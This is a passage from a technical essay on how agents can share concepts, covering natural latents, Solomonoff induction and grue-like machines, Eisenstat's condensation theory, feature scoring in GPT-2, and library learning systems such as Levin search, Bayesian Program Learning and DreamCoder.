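The theorem assumes that both agents use the same machine T. Wentworth and Lorell say in a footnote that the theorem can allow for two machines if the number of bits needed to simulate one on the other is added to both errors, ε and ε′. Suppose that this adds 300 bits to each. The limit, ε + 2ε′, then rises by 900 bits, which is nearly the length of the whole generator in the example. For a generator of a million bits, the same increase would be less than a thousandth of its length. The theorem therefore guarantees less agreement when the difference between the machines is large relative to the size of the concept.

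The philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 example shows how much this can matter. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and we have observed it by a certain time, or if it is blue and we have not. Every emerald observed by that time is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The second hypothesis seems more complicated because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But if our language had basic words for "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", we would need to mention a time to define "green".

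We can build a universal machine that favours grue by using a design from Milovanov's *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026). We start with an ordinary machine V, whose shortest program for "green forever" has, say, 10 bits, and whose shortest program for the grue sequence, "green 100 times, then blue forever", has 25. The new machine, W, prints the grue sequence whenever its input starts with a 1. If its input starts with 20 zeros, it runs the rest of the input on V. W can therefore run every program that V can, and the shortest program for any string is at most 20 bits longer on W than on V.

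After both inductors have seen the same 100 green emeralds, V gives odds of about 33,000 to 1 on green, counting only these programs. On W, the grue program is one bit long and the green program is 30 bits long, so W gives odds of about 500 million to 1 on blue.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the difference is temporary. If the next emerald is green, the grue program drops out of W's mixture, and W's forecasts from then on are the same as V's. Sterkenburg explains more generally that, for any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. But the customer and the bartender have only finite data, and someone could build a machine that switches colours after a million emeralds, or after more than anyone will ever observe.

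Milovanov uses this design for a different purpose, to find a universal machine for which no fast algorithm can solve the halting problem, even if it can look up which strings are incompressible. Earlier work had found a universal machine for which a fast algorithm can do this. So the choice of machine can affect even quite general properties of Kolmogorov complexity.

To see how a concept like grue could cause trouble in the bar, suppose that the bartender's machine has a built-in kind that is beer until midnight and wine afterwards, and that everyone has been drinking beer all evening. On this machine, a one-bit latent string describes every drink so far, whereas the customer's latent string is a 1,000-bit generator for beer. If the customer orders just before midnight, the bartender may well come back after midnight with wine and see nothing odd about it. The theorem doesn't rule this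 out, because the customer's machine would need generators for both beer and wine, or about 2,000 bits, to simulate the bartender's machine. With an error that large, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Excluding such machines as unnatural would require an argument for a preferred machine, and Sterkenburg observes that such arguments look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias. An inductive bias is a set of assumptions that makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others before it sees any data.

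The philosopher Sven Neth has shown that the reply about the long run also conflicts with another common defence of Solomonoff induction. Defenders use the long-run reply to answer the objection that M depends on the machine, since different versions of M almost surely converge on data from a computable source. They answer the objection that M is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. As Sterkenburg restates Neth's dilemma, one can't use both defences because two computable approximations need not converge.

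For example, suppose a slow program generates bits that look random. A predictor with a tight time limit can't run this program, so it always gives each bit a probability of one half. A predictor with a looser limit learns to predict every bit. Both approximate M and see the same data, yet they never agree. We could ensure agreement by giving both predictors the same limit, but the agreement would then result from an assumption we built into them.

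Any real customer and bartender are in the same position as these approximations, yet people do agree about kinds of things. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they heard the word. The speed of word learning fits two explanations. The world may contain natural latents that any good learner would find, or babies and adults may agree because they have similar brains, and so in effect similar machines.

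### Is the generator a concept?

The generator does better on the agreement test than on the other three, at least when the two agents have the same machine, background and strings. A short program can compute the generator from a single drink, whereas recovering the coin's bias took many flips. But Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no general procedure can confirm that a given string is a natural latent.

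The bartender can make a new drink because the generator is separate from the noise. Different kinds of drink also have separate generators. But within one generator, nothing separates the glass from the liquid, so a customer couldn't ask for the same liquid in another glass.

It is also unclear whether M contains the generator as a part. One program in M stores the generator and adds each drink's noise. Another stores the whole of drink 1 and makes each later drink by replacing the noise. Both programs take about 1,600 bits for three drinks, so they have similar weights in M, and both need about 200 more bits to specify a fourth drink. Only the redundancy condition favours the generator over the whole of drink 1, and Solomonoff induction doesn't impose that condition. The two inductors in the bar therefore have to search for natural latents as a separate step from prediction.

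For the same reason, it is hard to say whether M uses the concept. The first program's forecasts depend on its generator, since altering the generator would change the next drink it predicts. The second program would make the same forecasts but has no separate generator to alter. Whether the concept helps with new tasks depends on what the strings share. A generator that describes the liquid would help predict how the drink tastes, but a serial number that satisfied the same two conditions would help predict only the next serial number.

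## How a picture of two red squares can be divided into reusable parts

A natural latent is a single string that everything in a group shares, so it can't describe three drinks where one pair shares a glass and another pair shares a liquid. In condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, a description can have many parts, each labeled with the data it is about. We score the description by how much of it we have to read to answer questions.

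Demski explains the theory with an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with one or more of these questions, and fetches every notebook tagged with any question the guest asks. Demski counts only the total amount of text fetched, where less is better, and ignores shelf space and the clerk's effort in working out the answers.

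Suppose the list includes fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. If each notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, the clerk has to fetch that chapter twice for a guest who asks about both subjects. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. Nobody would have a reason to create the third notebook if guests only asked one question at a time. Putting everything into one notebook would also avoid the duplication, but every guest would have to pay for the whole library.

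### The two squares

In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Jeremy Gillen applies this idea to an image of two red squares on a black background. Each observation is a pixel's colour and location. A top program can look up entries in a list of strings, and with the full list it must print the whole picture. To score a set of pixels, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still gets those pixels right, then add up the lengths of the top program and the remaining strings.

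The ideal list has one string for "red square" and one for each particular square. Gillen doesn't give lengths, but suppose the picture is 100 by 100 pixels, the top program takes 60 bits, and the string for "red square" takes 100 bits. A square with sides of 20 pixels can be in 6,561 places, so each square's position takes 13 bits.

| Pixels asked about | What the program needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
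| One background pixel | Top program | 60 bits |
| One pixel in a square | Top program, "red square", one position | 173 bits |
| All 400 pixels of one square | Top program, "red square", one position | 173 bits |
| The whole picture | Everything | 186 bits |

Describing one pixel by itself takes about 38 bits, 24 for the colour and 14 for the location, so single pixels score poorly. A whole square and the whole picture both score near the minimum.

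Other arrangements need more bits to answer at least one question. If each square had its own complete 113-bit description, the whole picture would take 286 bits. If the description of a red square were part of the top program, a background pixel would take 160 bits. If both positions were in one string, a single square would take 186 bits instead of 173. But the whole picture would still take 186 bits in the last two cases, so the length of its shortest program gives us no reason to separate the parts.

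Some of Gillen's rules make it possible to delete parts. Without the second position, the program prints black where the second square should be, so the rules have to allow errors in pixels other than the requested ones. Each pixel has a location label so that the program can keep track of which one it is printing when parts are missing. Kaarel Hänni pointed out that one could cheat in long lists by adding a bit to selected strings so that their places in the list convey information. Gillen prevents this by counting the information needed to manage the list, such as the length of each string, as part of the top program.

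### The score for random variables

Eisenstat's paper states the theory for random variables. The answers to the questions are the *given variables* X₁, …, Xₙ. Demski suggests thinking of them as whatever we already want to know, and they need not be direct observations. The notebooks are latent variables, and each latent *contributes* to a set of given variables, which are its tags. We must be able to compute every given variable from the latents that contribute to it.

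Write Y_A for the latent that contributes to the set A, and H for entropy in bits. The conditioned score of a set of questions B is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose sets contain A and more), over all A that overlap B

The condition is there because a clerk who fetches a notebook always also fetches every notebook that has all the same tags and more. The notebook on fluid mechanics can therefore be written for a reader who already has the one on differential equations. The latents we fetch determine the answers, so the score is never below H(X_B), the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if the score equals this minimum for every possible set of questions.

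Jan Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation* (2026). A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. This takes four random bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares ways of storing them, with an added column for keeping everything in one notebook.

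| Words asked about | Minimum | Each word filed whole | One notebook | Topic filed under all three | Topic filed under 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Filing the topic under all three words gives a perfect condensation. In the last column, someone looking up word 1 can't use the topic notebook, so word 1's own notebook has to include the topic. Anyone who looks up word 1 together with another word then reads the topic twice. The single notebook is perfectly compressed, but it is efficient only for someone who wants all three words.

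### Why a sequence predictor scores badly

Suppose 36 points in a plane form two groups, each made up of two clusters of nine. For simplicity, suppose that a group's centre takes 10 bits to specify, a cluster's position within its group takes 6, and a point's position within its cluster takes 5. Suppose also that each point's position exactly determines the centres of its cluster and group. Specifying all 36 points then takes 2 × 10 + 4 × 6 + 36 × 5 = 224 bits.

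One model goes through the points cluster by cluster, predicting each point from the ones before it. It has no variable for a cluster. Its latents are whatever is new about each point, and the latent for point 5 contributes to point 5 and every later point. A second model, of a kind common in machine learning, draws one random vector and uses a neural network to turn it into all the points at once. A third model has a latent for each group, each cluster and each point.

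| Points asked about | Minimum | Sequential model | One random vector | Model with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 21 | 21 | 224 | 21 |
| Point 36 | 21 | 224 | 224 | 21 |
| The last nine | 61 | 224 | 224 | 61 |
| All 36 | 224 | 224 | 224 | 224 |

We couldn't find the centres exactly from real points, so the model with clusters wouldn't be perfect. Suppose all clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals. We can learn almost nothing about the shape from a single point, so a question about that point can take up to log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits more than it should. The model with clusters would still do far better than the others on most questions.

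All three models can assign the same probability to every arrangement of the points, so no measure of total prediction error can distinguish them. The sequential model also scores perfectly on any opening stretch, such as the first 20 points. Solomonoff's universal mixture M is defined by the probabilities it gives to opening stretches of a sequence, and a sequential model can assign such probabilities without concepts. Having a variable for each cluster does not improve the score of a predictor that always has the whole history and only predicts what comes next, but it does help an agent that has to answer many different questions about parts of what it has seen.

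### When a perfect condensation exists

The amount by which a score exceeds its minimum is the sum of two quantities, neither of which can be negative. One is any dependence among the fetched latents that the conditioning in the score doesn't account for. The other is the uncertainty that remains about those latents once we know the answers. A perfect condensation therefore has to meet two conditions:

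- Each given variable, taken alone, determines every latent that contributes to it.
- Once we know the latents whose sets contain A and more, the latent for A depends on no other latents except those whose sets lie inside A.

The drinks example, where natural latents failed, meets both conditions if we assign the glass to drinks 1 and 2 and the liquid to drinks 2 and 3. We can determine the glass from either of its two drinks, and likewise the liquid, and the glass and the liquid are independent.

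The illness that causes fever and cough fails the condition about single variables, because neither symptom reveals for certain whether someone is ill. The illness has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and each symptom adds 0.49 bits once the illness is known to be present or absent. Describing a symptom without reference to the illness takes 0.66 bits. A question about fever alone therefore requires 0.96 bits with the illness and 0.66 without it, while a question about both symptoms requires 1.46 bits with the illness and 1.32 without it. If there are more symptoms of the same kind, including the illness starts to save bits when a question covers three of them, and it saves more than one bit when a question covers ten.

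Demski says that if a perfect condensation exists, the best set of notebooks doesn't depend on how often guests ask each question. In the medical example, no set of notebooks is best for every question, so whether the illness should have a notebook depends on what people usually ask.

For some data, no condensation comes close to perfect. Demski attributes this to the fact that interaction information can be negative. The process that emits two random bits and then compares them is a simple example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the random bits and X₃ the result of the comparison. Any two of the three variables are independent, yet any two determine the third. The usual formula for the information that three variables share is

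H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁, X₂) − H(X₁, X₃) − H(X₂, X₃) + H(X₁, X₂, X₃)

Here this equals 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit, and no notebook can contain −1 bits. If we file each variable separately, a guest who asks about all three has to read three bits, although two would be enough. We could instead file X₁ under 1 and 3, and X₂ under 2 and 3. Then no guest reads more than necessary, except one who asks only about X₃ and has to read two bits for a one-bit answer. We could equally have derived X₁ or X₂ from the other variables instead of X₃, so there are three such arrangements, and the score gives no reason to prefer any of them.

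In Eisenstat's definition, latents may contain information that the given variables don't determine. Demski sees this as a way to represent new concepts that people can't define in terms of old ones. But in a perfect condensation, the given variables determine all the latents.

### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat's main result describes how two agents agree when both have perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set A of those variables, one agent's latents for A and all larger sets containing A together determine the other agent's latents for the same sets, and vice versa.

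With two given variables, the proof is essentially the one for natural latents. Each variable alone determines the first agent's shared latent, and the variables are independent once we know the second agent's shared latent, so the second agent's latent determines the first agent's.

The theorem compares collections because two agents may encode the details differently. In the example with three words, one agent might record 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Another might record 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". We can easily translate between these records, but only if we know the topic.

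When scores are slightly above the minimum, some of the information in a concept can end up in neighbouring notebooks. Eisenstat's general theorem therefore compares one agent's latents with a somewhat larger collection of the other's, and limits how much about the first agent's latents that collection can leave undetermined. The limit gets looser as the latents depart further from the required pattern of independence.

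Natural latents for random variables are a special case of condensation. Given a natural latent, we can file it under every variable and put whatever else each variable contains in its own notebook. This gives a good condensation whose error is at most about twice that of the natural latent. Conversely, we can start from a good condensation and collect all the latents that contribute to more than one variable. This collection meets the looser redundancy condition because we can nearly recover it when any one variable is missing. It is a natural latent in the strict sense if almost all the shared information is filed under every variable. In the example of the overlapping glass and liquid, the shared information is filed under pairs of variables, so condensation gives two concepts, while the strict theory of natural latents has none.

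The two theories also differ in motivation. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach assumes too much objectivity, as if there were one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain how agents can share concepts without that assumption. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this difference, because whenever its conditions hold there is one correct set of latents, though agents may encode them differently.

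### Scoring features of trained networks

Eisenstat's paper specifies what a good condensation is but gives no procedure for finding one. Kirchner tested the score on small predictors, including GPT-2 small, an early language model. The tests recorded the network's internal activity at the end of each of 50,000 short stretches of text or artificial data. Kirchner then extracted features from this activity in three ways. A sparse autoencoder finds patterns that are rarely active at the same time, principal component analysis finds the directions of largest variation, and the third method picks directions at random. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and filed it under the positions in the text that it correlated with.

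One artificial dataset contained seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, each true 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the best possible score, and they scored best when each was "on" 15% of the time, although nobody had supplied that figure. The autoencoder also did best on the openings of children's stories, but it scored lower than principal component analysis when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. With only four features available, each of the autoencoder's features detected a single word, whereas each feature from principal component analysis covered about a fifth of the words and so conveyed more about the choice.

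On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than treating each word separately. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of given variables. A concept might be about the subject of a sentence, for example, but the subject isn't always at the same word position. Kirchner didn't test whether two representations with good scores agree, which is what the objectivity theorem is about. The experiments suggest that the score can rank sets of features, but they are not evidence that different networks have the same concepts.

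### Strings and the one-bit problem

The version for strings, which Gillen's picture illustrates, fails on a biased coin. Take 10,000 flips with 7,000 heads, and let each flip be a separate observation. Ideally, the top string would contain the bias and each remaining string would contain the rest of the information about one flip. If the bias is known to be 0.7, a flip contains only 0.88 bits on average, but no string that distinguishes heads from tails is shorter than one bit. The strings for the flips therefore take 10,000 bits whether or not the top string contains the bias, so including it only makes the description longer. Each flip would need a whole bit even if the coin landed heads 99,999 times in 100,000.

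Grouping the flips shortens the code for the whole series, but we then have to read more bits to answer a question about one flip. If we encode the flips in pairs, with the shortest code for two heads, a pair takes 1.81 bits on average and the whole series about 9,050. A question about one flip now takes 1.81 bits plus the top string, because we have to fetch both flips in the pair. With blocks of 100, the whole series takes at most about 8,910 bits, but a question about one flip means reading about 89 bits. Gillen says the model can either drop the 70% or form groups that score badly on small questions.

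One fix is to ask only about batches of flips, which makes the bias worth recording again. Wentworth and Lorell do something similar with 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. The bias is approximately a natural latent of the individual rolls, since any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it. But the error bound in their theorem grows with the number of observations, so they tighten it by treating the rolls as two observations of 500 each. In both cases, a person has to choose the batches. Grouping the die rolls only improves the bound, whereas in condensation grouping determines whether the bias is recorded in a notebook at all.

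Eisenstat has suggested a different fix, which Gillen describes as possibly unfinished. The top latent specifies a probability distribution over the other latents, and a latent with probability p is counted as −log₂ p bits instead of the length of a string. If the top latent specifies a bias of 0.7, a head takes 0.51 bits and a tail takes 1.74. All 10,000 flips take 8,813 bits, the same as for a predictor that knows the bias, plus the bits for the top latent. Each flip still has its own latent.

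Gillen sees this as a natural extension of the existing rules. The top program already has to record the length of each string, which amounts to treating all strings of that length as equally likely. The repair allows other distributions. Gillen finds the result theoretically cleaner but harder to apply to examples. Since most useful concepts are larger than one bit, the version with plain strings is usually good enough.

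### Almost perfect condensation

Even in the version for random variables, the coin's bias doesn't give a perfect condensation. If the bias is equally likely to be any of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, recording it takes 3.2 bits. Answering a question about one flip then takes about 4 bits, although 1 bit is enough, because a single flip reveals little about the bias. A definition of concepts that requires perfect condensation therefore excludes the coin's bias, which makes it too strict.

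In 2026 Eisenstat published a looser definition, almost perfect condensation, which also has a version for strings. It limits the number of latents and requires that we can recover each latent, with little error, from any sufficiently large selection of the variables it contributes to, rather than from each of those variables alone. The latents must also approximately have the independence pattern required for perfect condensation. An additional condition, well-separatedness, requires the sets of variables for different latents to differ enough for us to tell the latents apart.

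Eisenstat expects that if two almost perfect condensations of the same data are both well-separated, their latents match one to one. If neither is well-separated, each latent of one should still be nearly determined by a few latents of the other. Eisenstat has outlined how these results would follow from the general objectivity theorem for random variables, which has been proved, but has not published them as full theorems. For strings, there are proof sketches for two arrangements of latents. A complete one-to-one matching may need an extra assumption, perhaps that every latent is necessary.

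If the conditioned score is low, the conditions on recovery and independence hold to within an error no larger than the amount by which the score exceeds its minimum. The converse requires a stronger recovery condition, because the score covers questions about a single flip, which the looser definition excludes by design.

It is also unclear how much real data has an almost perfect condensation. In a picture of a tree, we might want one latent for the tree's position and rough shape, and another for the shape of a large branch. To keep them separate, we would need to recover the rough shape without looking at pixels near the branch. But a large branch affects the tree's rough shape, so we can't. The definition works best when details are much smaller than the things they belong to, but many ordinary objects have details of every size.

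Two agents can agree in a weaker sense when they describe a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one at each step. One agent might record the position halfway along, then a quarter and three quarters of the way, and so on. Another might start a third of the way along. Both ways of organising the walk have exactly the right pattern of independence. Few of their latents match, but a few of one agent's recorded positions are enough to estimate each position the other recorded. The same may be true of people who divide a day or a coastline at different points.

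### Demski's doubts about the model

Demski has two reservations about condensation as a model of thought, besides the problem of data that has no good condensation. One is that it ignores computing time, since the clerk can follow any instructions in a notebook instantly. A notebook containing the instruction "run every program of up to 1,000 bits for a billion years" counts as short. A real agent might well prefer a longer notebook that it can use quickly.

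Demski also finds the retrieval rule artificial. The results depend on guests asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every notebook with a matching tag. But we could treat "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" as a single question. We could also let the top notebook contain a procedure for deciding what to fetch next, which seems more like how people look things up. The best solution would then be the trivial one of writing a separate, compressed answer for every possible question and fetching only that. No two questions would share a notebook, so there would be no concepts.

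Penalizing storage would rule out this solution, because separate answers repeat much of the same text. If only storage mattered, the best solution would be to compress everything together. Demski suggests that a theory somewhat like condensation might exist between these extremes, but nobody has worked it out. For now, the assumption that shared information should have its own notebook depends on a particular retrieval rule, which Demski concedes is hard to justify except by its results.

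### Condensed parts under the four tests

Perfect condensations are close to the best case for the recovery test, because we can recover from each given variable all the concepts that contribute to it. The two squares are a harder case, because a single red pixel is compatible with many shapes, although all 400 pixels of one square are enough to determine its size, colour and position. As with the coin's bias, we can recover the concept only from a large enough part of the data.

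The score directly rewards separateness. Changing the colour in the string for "red square" to blue turns both squares blue, and changing one position moves only one square. The separation is incomplete, because a position is useless without the string that says what to draw there. M doesn't directly reward separateness. Its programs include one that keeps the four strings apart and others that scramble them together, and these may be about equally long. In a perfect condensation, the organised description is also as short as possible, apart from overhead, so M gives programs that use it substantial weight, but the scrambled ones are no less probable.

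Two agents with perfect condensations agree on what each concept contains, as long as they have the same given variables. The customer and the bartender needed a similar assumption about drinks. The theorem doesn't apply if one agent asks about pixels and another about whole rows of the picture. Agents can also have equally good imperfect condensations and still disagree about which variables are basic, as the comparison of two random bits shows.

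Every string that remains after Gillen's deletions is needed for some pixel we asked about, so the program's output depends on it. The parts are also easy to reuse within the same picture, since a third red square would add only 13 bits for its position and perhaps a small change to the top program. Whether they can be reused for entirely new tasks depends on the list of questions. The number of sides of a square would be useful in a geometry lesson, but condensation gives it a separate notebook only if that would reduce the number of bits needed to answer some question on the list.

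## Why a predictor with limited time gains from a library of subroutines

In the theory of condensation, an agent has reason to divide its knowledge into parts because it then has less to read when it answers a question. If the agent has to search for its programs, stored parts can also make that search faster, a benefit the theory leaves out because it ignores computing time.

### What a library adds to a universal machine

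Adding a library of subroutines to a universal machine shortens the shortest description of any string by at most a constant c, by the invariance theorem. This constant is the length of a preface that defines the subroutines for the original machine.

With twenty subroutines of 100 bits each, c is a little over 2,000 bits. Building them into the machine lowers the main term in Solomonoff's error bound by about 700 at most, over an infinite sequence. The universal mixture M would get much of this benefit without the built-in library, because some of its programs begin by defining the same subroutines. If the data use the subroutines often enough, those programs are shorter than ones that write them out each time.

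### What a library adds to a search

Suppose an agent has 20 primitive instructions and tries programs one at a time. The program it needs performs the same three-step routine twice, so it is one of 20⁶ six-step programs. If the routine becomes a twenty-first primitive, the program has only two steps and is one of 21² candidates.

| | 20 primitives | 20 primitives and the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Program that performs the routine twice | 64,000,000 candidates, 25.9 bits | 441 candidates, 8.8 bits |
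| Six-step program that doesn't use it | 64,000,000 candidates, 25.9 bits | 85,766,121 candidates, 26.4 bits |

The routine shortens the first program by 17.1 bits. Defining it takes three steps at 4.3 bits each, or 13.0 bits, and it only has to be defined once. The first program alone therefore saves more bits than the definition uses, if we ignore the few bits that mark where the definition ends. If each program used the routine only once, it would take two programs to save that many bits. Programs that never use the routine get slightly longer, because every step is now a choice among 21 options.

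Each bit saved halves the number of candidates, so saving about 17 bits makes the search about 145,000 times shorter. At a thousand candidates per second, it takes less than half a second instead of almost 18 hours. A predictor with unlimited time can ignore this saving, since 17 bits hardly matter in a description of a million bits.

The agent still has to find the routine. If an easier task that needs only the routine comes first, the agent can find the routine among 20³ = 8,000 candidates, save it, and then solve the harder task by trying at most 441 more. If the harder task comes first, the agent has to search through the 64 million, and the library helps only with later tasks.

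### Solomonoff's plan for a machine that learns from easier problems

Solomonoff worked on this idea for decades. In *LevinSearch79* (1979), he planned a machine that would solve an ordered sequence of induction problems. It would use Leonid Levin's search method, which also handles programs that never halt.

Levin's method starts with a probability for every candidate program. We choose a small time limit T and run each program for at most pT, where p is its probability. If no program solves the problem, we double T and start again. A program that never halts wastes only its own share of the time. The shares in one round add up to at most T, because the probabilities add up to at most 1.

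Suppose the solution has probability p and takes t seconds to run and check. The search finds it in the first round where T exceeds t/p, when T is at most 2t/p. The earlier rounds together take less time than this one, so the whole search takes at most 4t/p. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* gives the limit as 2t/p, but a factor of two makes little difference when t/p is measured in years.

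Solomonoff called t/p the "conceptual jump size" of a problem. It is an upper limit on the difficulty, since the machine may find a faster solution than the one its trainer has in mind. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* quotes a 1997 article in which Ray Solomonoff explains that any "concept" can be represented here by a string of computer instructions, a "macro", so a concept in this sense is a reusable piece of program.

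The machine keeps what it has learned in a "guiding probability distribution" over programs. At first, every instruction is equally likely at each step. After solving a problem, the machine updates the distribution so that solutions resembling earlier ones become more probable. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule. If there are 20 primitives, and one of them accounts for 19 of the 80 steps in earlier solutions, its probability rises from 1/20 to (19 + 1)/(80 + 20) = 1/5.

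A better version compresses all the earlier solutions together. Solomonoff considers a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has probability 10⁻¹⁶. Finding it takes about 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If compression halves the length of its code, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds.

This speed-up doesn't require a library in the strict sense. Suppose that in earlier solutions, instruction A was almost always followed by B and then C. A compressor that predicts each instruction from the preceding ones will then give B, and then C, a probability close to 1 after A. Finding the six-step program ABCABC now involves about two uncertain choices, as it would if ABC were a primitive. But the machine has stored only which instructions tend to follow which, not a named routine that can be called with different arguments. Solomonoff wanted the distribution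 to identify useful subfunctions and the contexts where they apply, and said that fast compressors did this only to some extent.

Solomonoff also wanted the machine to keep several solutions to each problem. With two solutions to each of ten problems, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to describe the whole set. The machine would compress all of these descriptions and use perhaps the shortest 30. Solomonoff compared this to science, where people often build new theories from parts of failed ones. A learner that keeps only its best program discards parts of other programs that it might have reused.

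The order of the problems matters a great deal. Solomonoff says in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that plain Levin search is practical only for very small problems, because its running time grows exponentially with their size. The trainer therefore has to divide a hard problem into small enough steps. By choosing those steps, the trainer also chooses which concepts the machine will learn.

Others have built systems of this kind. *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002) describes a searcher that stores and reuses successful code. The searcher learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks after practising on simpler tasks with a small formal language. Özkural's *Gigamachine* (2017) describes an implementation of Solomonoff's design for desktop computers, with updates that reuse whole solutions and look for frequent subprograms.

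### Learning a handwritten character from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) applied these ideas to visual concepts using Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a character as a small program for drawing it. Lake and his colleagues collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems.

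To invent a character, BPL chooses a number of strokes and builds each from a library of short pen movements. It then chooses where each stroke starts, for example at the end of an earlier stroke or somewhere along it. These choices form a program, which BPL runs with small random changes in the movements, position and overall shape to draw an example of the character. BPL learned its library and the probabilities of the choices from 30 alphabets that were not in the tests.

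Given an image of a new character, BPL searches for programs that could have drawn it and keeps the five best. To classify a second image, it adjusts those programs to fit it and calculates how probable the second image is given the first. In the main test, BPL was given one image of an unfamiliar character and had to pick the image of the same character from 20 others, all from one alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

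| | Errors |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
| BPL | 3.3% |
| BPL without what it had learned about how drawings of a character vary | 11.0% |
| BPL restricted to one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Neural network designed for this task | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

With five background alphabets instead of 30, BPL's error rate was 4.3% or 4.0%, and the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% or 22.3%, depending on which five were used. In another test, people and BPL each drew new examples of a character, and judges tried to identify the machine's drawings. The judges were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When BPL lacked the learned variation, they were right 80% of the time.

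The comparison with neural networks favored BPL, which learned from recordings of pen strokes as well as images, while the networks had only the images. Lake and colleagues also built the causal structure of writing into BPL. They say that it still misses things people notice, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional crossbar of a 7. Its advantage lasted, however, and *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that BPL had held the record on the hardest version of the task, in which systems may not train on artificially altered copies of the images.

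### DreamCoder

BPL's library contains only pen movements. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that creates libraries in several domains and uses old routines to define new ones. DreamCoder repeats three phases:

- While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. A neural network looks at each task and suggests which instructions are likely to be useful.
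- In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that the solutions share and adds some of it to the library.
- In the "dreaming" phase, it trains the network on tasks that it has already solved and on new ones made by running random programs from the library.

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the method to concepts of events, writes the score for a library as a description length:

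total = length(library) + Σ length(program for task i, given the library)

This resembles a two-part description, with the library as the model. But the library consists of separate functions, and each program is penalized only for the ones it calls. The score includes one penalty for storing a routine and another for each call to it, so a routine is worth adding only if the tasks use it enough.

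Shared code can be hard to see. DreamCoder's first programs for doubling every number in a list and for subtracting one from every number look different. Both apply an operation to each element, a pattern programmers call "map", but they contain the same text for it only after they are rewritten. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs within the limits that Ellis and colleagues set. DreamCoder represents them all in a structure of about a million nodes, which it can compute in minutes.

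Search difficulty is roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the number of steps in the program and breadth is the number of likely options at each step. A library reduces depth but increases breadth, as in going from 20⁶ to 21². The network reduces breadth by ruling out unlikely options.

On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list. It used this to build a function that finds the largest element, then one that finds the nth largest, and then a program that sorts a list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program needs five library calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

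Before training, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems, such as turning a name into initials, within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other problems, it solved 79.6%. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and general operations on lists and learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. While learning these, it built vector operations and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electrostatic force.

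These results suggest that an explicit library helps more than habits alone. DreamCoder solved fewer new problems when it lacked the library or the network, or when it saved whole solutions without looking for shared parts. On drawing and tower-building tasks, no alternative solved more than 60%, while the full system solved nearly all. Performance also tended to be better when the library had more layers of routines built on other routines (a correlation of 0.79), although this doesn't establish that the layers caused the improvement.

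### Later systems

Researchers have since replaced most parts of DreamCoder. *VeriBase* (2026) describes several successors. Stitch finds shared code more efficiently than DreamCoder, and LILO combines Stitch with a language model that writes programs and documents the routines. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver build libraries of lemmas for mathematical proofs, and VeriBase builds them for theorems about software. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) describes methods that use known equations to look for common structure, so that different ways of writing the same formula matter less.

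A language model can also provide the probabilities for the search. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) reconsiders Levin's guarantees when a language model replaces a universal machine. This guidance can make a search fast without an explicit library. But *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) calls neural-guided search "amnesiac" when it doesn't carry solutions over from one problem to the next.

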